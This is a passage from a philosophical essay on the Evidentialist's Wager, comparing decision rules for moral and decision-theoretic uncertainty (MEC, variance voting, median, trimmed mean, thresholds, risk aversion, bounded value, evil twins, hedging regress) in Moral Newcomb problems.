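Baker has more sympathy for a version that converts choiceworthiness into utility on a curve that flattens out. With a ceiling of 100, the moderate option A in the earlier example has an expected utility of about 10 and option B about 5, so you no longer have to follow the theory with 0.001% credence. But the ceiling also shrinks differences that ought to matter. Suppose A is worth 100,000 and B nothing on one theory, which has 49% credence, while B is worth 10,000 and A nothing on another, which has 51%. The curve converts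 both figures to roughly 100, so B has the higher expected utility, by about 51 to 49, even though A has ten times as much at stake on a theory that is almost as likely to be true.

You may also be unsure whether to be averse to risk at all. Then you need to weigh MEC against the risk-averse rule, and the stakes according to MEC are far higher, or even infinite. Baker observes that the reasoning of the Evidentialist's Wager would favour MEC, provided we can compare the stakes of the two rules. This is awkward for anyone who hopes that a better theory of risk will save the wager from fanaticism, because the same hedging that leads them from CDT to EDT would lead them from the risk-averse rule back to MEC, which is fanatical.

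A third proposal, knowledge-first decision theory, lets you ignore possibilities you know to be false, even if your credence in them isn't quite zero. This might let you dismiss a stranger's promise of an astronomical reward for your wallet. But we don't know that every high-stakes moral theory is false. Some forbid murder whatever the consequences, and others imply that our choices matter enormously because of their effects on the far future.

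There are also "amplified" theories, which give the same verdicts as a familiar theory for the same reasons but multiply the stakes by a large number. Since the two theories agree about every case, it is hard to find evidence against only one of them. The knowledge-first proposal doesn't help much with the wager either, because if a fifth of decision theorists favour one-boxing, few people could claim to know that EDT is false.

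The other main response on behalf of MEC is statistical normalisation, which rescales each theory's valuations before adding them up. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord defend a version called variance voting, which gives every theory's valuations a variance of 1. The aim is to give theories with equal credence equal influence.

Baker objects that this makes the rule insensitive to stakes. Suppose you divide your credence equally between Peter Singer's very demanding view of our duty to help people in poverty and Dudeism, a religion modelled on *The Big Lebowski* that advises you to take it easy. Intuitively, you should put far more of your time and money into helping people than into taking it easy. But after normalisation, the two views have equal influence on your decision. Normalisation prevents fanaticism but also removes the reason to hedge in favour of whichever theory has more at stake.

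### Other rules for Moral Newcomb

Baker concludes that MEC compares badly with rules that were never fanatical. If one of these rules also gave sensible advice about Newcomb problems, it would undermine the defence that every approach has the same problem.

Suppose you have 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, a million other people face Moral Newcomb, and your one-boxing makes each of them 1 percentage point more likely to one-box. The stakes are then about 88,000 lives on EDT and one life on CDT. Weighted by your credences, that is about 880 lives in favour of one-boxing and 0.99 in favour of two-boxing, so the meta expected value rule favours one-boxing.

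My Favourite Theory favours two-boxing, because you find CDT more probable. It would do so however many correlated agents there were.

*Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (Szabo, Such et al., 2023) proposes two alternatives to MEC. One is to choose the option with the highest median valuation. To find an option's median, you order the theories' valuations of it from lowest to highest and take the one with at most half of your credence on either side. When there are only two theories, the median is the valuation of the more probable one, so this rule also favours two-boxing.

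Their other proposal is the trimmed mean, which uses a cut-off *k* below 50%. For each option, you discard the lowest valuations, up to a total credence of *k*, do the same with the highest, and take the credence-weighted sum of the rest. With a cut-off of 5%, you discard EDT and take both boxes, but with a cut-off of 0.5%, you keep EDT and take only box B. Szabo and colleagues prove that theories can systematically dominate this rule if and only if their total credence exceeds *k*. They also prove that the median isn't fanatical at any credence below one half, whereas MEC is fanatical at every credence above zero.

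Variance voting also favours two-boxing. With two options, a variance of 1 means that each theory's valuations are 2 units apart. After weighting by credence, two-boxing is ahead by 1.98 units on CDT and behind by 0.02 on EDT. These figures are the same whether there are no correlated agents or 10<sup>16</sup>.

Several rules avoid the wager's conclusion, but they can also lead to bad choices in cases that don't involve fanaticism. The table compares the rules on Moral Newcomb at 1% credence in EDT and on *Empty Box* at the original 10%. The last column is a variant of *Empty Box* with a stick of gum in box A.

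| Rule | Moral Newcomb | Empty Box | Empty Box with gum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta expected value | One box | One box | One box |
| My Favourite Theory | Two boxes | No preference | Two boxes |
| Highest median | Two boxes | No preference | Two boxes |
| Trimmed mean, 5% cut-off | Two boxes | One box | One box |
| Variance voting | Two boxes | One box | Two boxes |

In *Empty Box*, CDT ranks the two options equally, so My Favourite Theory and the median give you no reason to leave the empty box, even though you lose nothing by leaving it. Letting the less probable theory break ties would fix this case, but not one where box A contains a stick of gum. CDT then favours two-boxing, so both rules recommend taking the gum, even though EDT says this gives up an expected $980,000. This holds even at 51% credence in CDT and 49% in EDT.

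Variance voting gives the right answer in the original case because it leaves an indifferent theory's valuations unchanged, so EDT's valuations determine the choice. It fails when there is gum in the box because it scales up the value of the gum until it counts as much as the money.

The trimmed mean does best in the table, but only because 10% is above the cut-off and 1% is below it. At 5% credence in EDT, it would rank the options in *Empty Box* equally, and at slightly more than 5% it would give EDT its full weight. With only two theories, it simply excludes any theory whose credence is at or below the cut-off. Szabo and colleagues suggest that moderate trimming is probably the best compromise between sensitivity to stakes and sensitivity to credence.

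### Where the parallel with ethics breaks

Normalisation is easier to defend in ethics than in decision theory. If a Kantian's reasons and a utilitarian's have no common unit, we need some other way to put them on one scale, and giving each theory equal influence is at least a principled way. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord originally proposed variance voting for theories that we can't otherwise compare.

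EDT and CDT can share one value function, so they already have a common unit. Variance voting treats a life as worth about 1/88,000 as much on EDT as on CDT in the example with a million correlated agents, and 1/8.8 as much with no correlated agents. It is hard to see why the relative value of a life should depend on how many strangers are facing boxes. My Favourite Theory also loses one of its attractions here, that it doesn't require comparing stakes across theories.

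If the universe is finite, the common unit also helps the wager by limiting how small a credence can determine what you do. In ethics, amplified theories can raise the stakes without limit. EDT has no values of its own to amplify, so the high stakes have to come from correlated agents. The number of these agents is an empirical question, but it is limited in a finite universe. The limit on credences disappears if the universe is infinite, or if we treat utilitarianism combined with EDT as a moral theory in its own right, since that theory could have amplified versions.

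Beckstead and Thomas have a further argument about moral uncertainty that doesn't transfer easily to uncertainty between EDT and CDT. Suppose that you and every moral theory you find at all credible rank gambles by expected utility. Suppose also that you prefer one gamble to another whenever every theory ranks it at least as high and some theory ranks it higher. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that your utility function is a weighted sum of the theories' utility functions. So unless the theories exactly cancel out, any credence at all in a reckless theory makes you reckless, even if you can't compare the theories' stakes. But the argument assumes that all the theories assign the same probabilities to each gamble's outcomes, and EDT and CDT can assign different ones.

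The parallel also fails because Baker suggests a way out for MEC that defenders of the wager can't accept. On this view, people should hedge between moral theories but simply follow the correct decision theory, even if they don't know which it is. If the correct decision theory isn't fanatical, you could then apply it to moral uncertainty without worrying that you might be wrong about it. But the view also implies that there is no reason to hedge between EDT and CDT, and the wager depends on such hedging.

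## Where the two sides part: small credences, risk aversion and opposed agents

If fanaticism is a problem for nearly everyone, an altruist who wants to keep taking both boxes needs a reason to resist this particular wager. She could ignore decision theories she finds very improbable, or be averse to risk. She could doubt that her choice is good news about what distant strangers will do, since some of them may want the opposite of what she wants. Or she could refuse to hedge between decision theories at all.

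### Ignoring small credences

The simplest remedy is to ignore any decision theory if your credence in it is below some threshold. If the threshold is one in a million, someone whose credence in EDT is lower than that no longer has to leave behind a box that would save hundreds of millions of people. In *Metanormative Regress* (2024), a paper about uncertainty over norms, Tarsney lists thresholds among the ways you might act on a norm you doubt, but he doesn't find them promising.

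A threshold that low removes the most fanatical cases, but it makes no difference to an altruist with 1% credence in EDT. The threshold would have to be above 1% to block the wager for her, and ignoring 1% chances is reckless in ordinary life. A doctor who ignored them would prescribe a hiccup remedy with a 1% chance of killing the patient.

Like the cut-off in the trimmed mean, a threshold can make a small change in credence reverse the decision. Suppose your threshold is 1%, your own box A holds a trillion doses, and 10<sup>16</sup> other people face the ordinary problem. You should take both boxes if your credence in EDT is 0.99%, but leave box A behind if it is 1.01%.

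Your choice can also depend on whether you count similar theories separately. Suppose you have 98.8% credence in CDT, 0.6% in EDT and 0.6% in functional decision theory, which also favours one-boxing. A million other people are faintly correlated with you, so about 88,000 lives are at stake on EDT, and assume the same for functional decision theory. If you count the two theories separately, you ignore them because each has less than 1% credence, and you take both boxes. If you count them as one non-causal view with 1.2% credence, that view favours one-boxing by more than 1,000 lives after weighting, and you should leave box A.

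Neither way of counting is clearly right. EDT and functional decision theory agree about Newcomb's problem but disagree elsewhere. In the smoking lesion problem, a gene causes both a desire to smoke and cancer, so smoking is evidence of cancer without causing it. On the usual account, EDT recommends abstaining, while functional decision theory agrees with CDT that you may as well smoke. CDT also comes in several versions. If you divided your 98.8% credence in it equally among a hundred versions, each would fall below the threshold and you would have no theory left.

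You could avoid this by applying the threshold to verdicts instead of theories. You would add up your credence in every theory that favours one-boxing, and ignore the total only if it was below 1%. Dividing the theories more finely would then make no difference. But your 0.6% credence in EDT would count in Newcomb's problem, where other theories agree with it, and not in the smoking lesion, where none do. There would also still be a jump at 1%.

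### Being averse to risk

A risk-averse altruist might decline the wager because she would probably be giving up a life for nothing. The obvious way to develop this reasoning is to combine EDT with a theory of risk aversion, but Wilkinson argues in *Can an evidentialist be risk-averse?* (2022) that in practice an evidentialist must be risk-neutral about moral choices.

Suppose you can save one person for certain or take a 1 in 37 chance of saving 38. The gamble saves slightly more people in expectation, but a risk-averse person may prefer the sure thing. There are two standard ways to represent her preference. She can value outcomes on a curve that flattens out, such as the square root of the number of lives saved. Or she can use Buchak's rule, which adjusts the probabilities:

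$$REU=u_1+\sum_{j=2}^{n}(u_j-u_{j-1})\,r\big(P(O\ge u_j)\big)$$

Here $u_1,\dots,u_n$ are the option's possible utilities, ordered from worst to best. You start with the worst utility and add each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of doing at least that well. If *r* squares the probability, the gamble is worth only 38 ÷ 37², or about 0.03 lives.

Now suppose you face the same choice many times and care about the total. Good and bad luck average out, so the gamble's total becomes more and more likely to exceed the total from the sure thing. With square-root utility, 1,000 repetitions are enough to make the gamble better. With squared probabilities it takes about 16,500. (Wilkinson's draft gives 1,000 for both, which is too few for squared probabilities.)

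On EDT, every moral choice is like this. Taking the gamble is evidence that a great many correlated agents take similar gambles, and an altruist cares about all the results. So even a risk-averse evidentialist will usually prefer the option with the higher expected value.

In a finite universe there are exceptions. There may be too few correlated agents to overcome your risk aversion. With some bounded utility functions, such as $1-a^{-v}$, you never come to prefer the risk-neutral choice, however often the gamble is repeated. The same is true with a risk function that jumps at or very near a probability of 1. In an infinite universe, repetition makes the option with the higher expected value certain to turn out better, so you prefer it even with these functions.

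If you are unsure whether the universe is infinite, you can still resist the argument by bounding utility or by giving small enough probabilities no weight. Wilkinson replies that the probability of an infinite universe isn't small and may be above one half, and that denying the importance of a 50% chance of infinite gain would have bizarre implications elsewhere. He adds that anyone who finds risk neutrality absurd can treat his argument as a reason to reject EDT. That would lower your credence in EDT, but the wager can still work with a low credence.

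However, the averaging doesn't extend to doubt about EDT itself. The argument needs the correlated agents' luck to be independent, or at least to become nearly independent as they get farther apart. Predictors' mistakes meet this condition, but if EDT is false, one-boxing was a mistake for every agent, and adding more agents doesn't make this less likely. So an altruist can accept Wilkinson's argument and still be averse to the risk that EDT is false.

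To see how much this helps her, count two-boxing as zero on both theories. One-boxing is then worth −1 if CDT is correct and *S* if EDT is correct, where *S* is the stakes on EDT in lives. If you square your credence *p* in EDT, as Buchak's rule allows, you should one-box when

$$-1+(S+1)\,p^2>0,\qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad S>\frac{1}{p^2}-1$$

At 1% credence, the stakes on EDT now have to exceed 9,999 lives instead of 99. If each correlated agent is 1 percentage point more likely to one-box when you do, the wager needs the following numbers of them:

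| Credence in EDT | Risk-neutral | Squared credence |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 1,025 |
| 1% | 1,025 | 113,525 |
| One in a million | 11 million | 11 trillion |
| One in a trillion | 11 trillion | 10<sup>25</sup> |

The wager is weaker but still works. At 1% credence, it needs about one in 90 billion of the 10<sup>16</sup> people who could live on Earth. Risk aversion makes more difference at the fanatical end. If all 10<sup>16</sup> people face the problem, the lowest credence at which the wager works rises from one in 880 trillion to about one in 30 million. An infinite universe removes this limit too, unless the risk function gives small credences no weight at all, which amounts to a threshold. (The exact figures depend on counting two-boxing as zero, because Buchak's rule is sensitive to what else varies with the truth of EDT.)

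### Bounding value

A limit on value restricts the wager in a different way. One example is the bounded curve $1-e^{-v/M}$, where *v* is the number of lives saved and *M* sets how quickly the curve flattens. On this curve, all further lives saved are together worth only about *M* times as much as the next one. The stakes on EDT therefore can't be more than about *M* times the stakes on CDT, however many correlated agents there are.

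The wager fails at 1% credence only if *M* is about 99 or less. But then you should save one person for certain rather than take a 1% chance of saving everyone else in the world, which is hard to believe. If *M* is a billion, the wager still works at 1% and fails once your credence in EDT falls to about one in a billion. So a plausible bound rules out only the fanatical versions of the wager. It also has the problems of timidity that Beckstead and Thomas describe.

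### Evil twins and anti-correlated agents

Whether correlated agents strengthen the case for one-boxing depends on their values as well as their choices. The replies so far assume that they do strengthen it. But an evil twin who one-boxes when you do gets more resources for doing harm, so he counts against one-boxing. An anti-correlated agent who shares your values also counts against it, because your one-boxing is evidence that he two-boxes. An anti-correlated agent with opposed values counts in favour, since you want him to end up with less.

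There is reason to expect few anti-correlated agents, since people who reason well tend to survive and are likely to reason alike. It is less clear why most of them would share your values. If good reasoning is compatible with any goals, you might expect as many evil twins as good ones. Their effects would then cancel out, leaving only the 8.8 lives at stake in your own boxes, and at 1% credence in EDT you should take both.

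This resembles the many-gods objection to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued that you should believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. The objection is that a different god might punish people for that belief, and you have no more reason to expect the god who rewards it than one who punishes it.

In a footnote, MacAskill and colleagues accept that equal numbers of correlated and anti-correlated agents would cancel out, but they think an exact balance would be a striking coincidence. They say that if you doubt that correlated agents are more numerous, you should think that anti-correlated agents greatly outnumber them. EDT would then agree with CDT about Moral Newcomb, though with far more at stake.

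An exact balance is unlikely, but not knowing which side is larger has the same effect. Suppose a million agents are faintly correlated with you, with 600,000 on one side and 400,000 on the other, and you think the good twins and the evil twins are equally likely to be the majority. One-boxing is better by 17,600 lives elsewhere if the good twins are the majority and worse by 17,600 if the evil twins are, assuming the evil twins do as much harm with each dose as the good twins do good. The expected effect is zero, even though you are certain that the numbers aren't balanced. Since EDT uses your probabilities, the unlikelihood of an exact balance doesn't show that the stakes are high.

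But if you lean even slightly toward one side, the stakes are large again. At 51% confidence that the good twins are in the majority, one-boxing is better by 352 lives elsewhere, which is more than enough to favour it at 1% credence in EDT. Any confidence above about 50.3% is enough. With 10<sup>16</sup> agents in the same proportions, your confidence only has to exceed 50% by less than one part in a trillion. The objection is therefore fragile, but the wager also depends on a minute difference in probability, which is much of what people dislike about fanaticism.

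The case for expecting more good twins than evil twins is partly inductive. You know of at least one agent with your values, yourself, and probably many others who are broadly similar. Wilkinson argues that unless agents elsewhere also tend to be correlated with you, you would be in a surprisingly special position. An evil twin could reason the same way and conclude that most agents share his values, but if everyone reasoned like this, most would be right.

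Evolution also provides some support, because creatures on other planets that evolved to avoid injury may well agree with us that suffering is bad. We can't infer much from this about designed minds, which make up nearly all of Bostrom's largest estimate. It also doesn't show that evolved creatures care about strangers, since a creature can think its own suffering is bad and be indifferent to the suffering of others. But indifferent agents don't cancel out good twins, so the wager requires only that more agents do good than do harm.

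I think these considerations justify confidence well above 50.3%. Someone might reply that the evidence is too poor to support any precise probability. If her confidence that good twins are in the majority could reasonably be anywhere from 40% to 60%, the effect of one-boxing elsewhere ranges from a loss of 3,520 lives to a gain of 3,520, and EDT doesn't rank the options.

DiGiovanni, in *Resolving radical cluelessness with metanormative bracketing* (2025), proposes a rule for similar cases in ethics. If some of the views you take seriously can't compare two options, you set those views aside and decide by the rest. If the rule applied here, you would set EDT aside and take both boxes, because CDT favours that. This would block the wager without a credence threshold, but stakes would still count among the remaining views. If you also have a little credence in a version of EDT on which the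 evidence favours good twins, you can't set that version aside, and its stakes may be large enough to decide the matter.

### Refusing to hedge

The most direct way to block the wager is to deny that you should hedge between decision theories. No number of correlated agents could then make you follow EDT if you weren't going to follow it anyway, but you would have to accept odd results in cases like *Empty Box*.

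But you might be wrong about hedging, and even a small credence in it can bring the wager back. Suppose you are 99% confident in My Favourite Theory and 1% confident that you should maximise meta expected value. Your credence in EDT is 1%, and a million other people are faintly correlated with you. One-boxing is better by about 879 lives in meta expected value, while under My Favourite Theory you follow CDT, on which two-boxing is better by one life. If you weight these figures by your confidence in each rule, one-boxing wins by 8.8 to 0.99.

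The argument works only if you hedge between the two rules. If you instead follow the rule you find most probable, you take both boxes. If you are unsure whether to hedge or to follow the most probable rule, you then have to decide whether to hedge between those two approaches as well.

Tarsney explains why this regress is a serious problem. If a norm applies to you only when you believe it, and you must use a higher norm to deal with any doubt about it, then someone who has doubts at every level could never be permitted to do anything.

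The levels can converge, with the range of values shrinking to a single number, if every rule you take seriously gives an option a value strictly between the highest and lowest values from the level below. But this requires strong assumptions, and My Favourite Theory violates them because it uses one of the values from the level below.

The regress can also let a small credence determine the decision. Suppose an option has a 99% chance of saving one life and otherwise saves nobody. At every level, you have 99% credence in maximising expected value and 1% in ranking options by their worst case. The worst case is always zero, so the option's expected value at level *k* is 0.99<sup>*k*</sup>. By level 917, the option ranks below saving 0.0001 of a life for certain under both rules.

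A recent argument tries to show that fanaticism wins even if you doubt it. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty*, imagines someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that value has an upper limit. She can choose between three options:

- Option A provides 50,000 units of value if value is bounded.
- Option B provides 10 billion units if value is unbounded.
- Option C provides a 1 in 10<sup>100</sup> chance of infinite value if value is unbounded.

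B seems better than A, since it offers far more at the same probability. Someone who maximises unbounded expected value would judge C better than B. By transitivity, C is better than A, so someone who is only 50% confident that value is unbounded should still act like a fanatic. Bentham's Bulldog extends the argument to views that ignore small probabilities, and to people with only one in 10 billion credence in fanaticism.

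Michael O'Connor, a commenter, objects that the argument needs a common scale for different theories of value. Bentham's Bulldog replies that it needs only some clear comparisons between them. This objection matters less for the wager because EDT and CDT share a value function. But ranking B above A requires letting the size of the payoff decide between two theories, which someone who refuses to hedge won't do. The extension to tiny credences also treats a credence in a theory like a chance in a lottery. The argument is therefore a problem for people who hedge and hope that a threshold or a bound will protect them, but it gives people who don't hedge no reason to start.

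Tarsney proposes to end the regress with a principle that applies to you whatever you believe about it. He suggests that you should respond appropriately to your beliefs about what you have reason to do, by which he means maximising expected choiceworthiness. On his view, what you rationally ought to do can depend on your beliefs about morality, but not on your beliefs about rationality. You should therefore hedge between moral theories, but if EDT and CDT are theories of rationality, being unsure which is correct is no reason to hedge between them.

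Tarsney has a reason to stop there, because his main argument for hedging in ethics doesn't carry over easily to decision theory. The argument uses a case from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski. You are evenly split between two moral theories and can choose a safe option worth 0 or a risky one with two equally likely outcomes. On each theory, one outcome is worth 1 and the other −2, but the theories disagree about which is which. Each theory alone gives the risky option an expected value of −0.5, so both favour the safe one. But suppose you also know that whichever theory is true, the outcome will be the one it values at 1. The risky option is then certain to be better, yet you would reject it if you simply followed the true theory. A similar case for theories of rationality would require you to be unsure what each theory recommends. Tarsney thinks this may be impossible, because their recommendations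 depend only on your own state of mind.

A defender of the wager could still turn the dispute into a moral one by treating utilitarianism combined with EDT as a moral theory, as MacAskill and colleagues suggest. But EDT's recommendations depend on your own probabilities, so Tarsney would class it as a theory of rationality. To make it a moral theory in his sense, the defender would have to claim that the fact that an act is evidence that strangers are saved is itself a moral reason to do it. That claim goes beyond EDT, but it is hard to be certain that it's false.

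If you maximise expected choiceworthiness, any credence in that claim revives the wager in a large enough universe. Tarsney allows that the principle ending the regress might instead require you to ignore tiny probabilities. In that case, the wager would fail for anyone whose credence in the claim was small enough to ignore.
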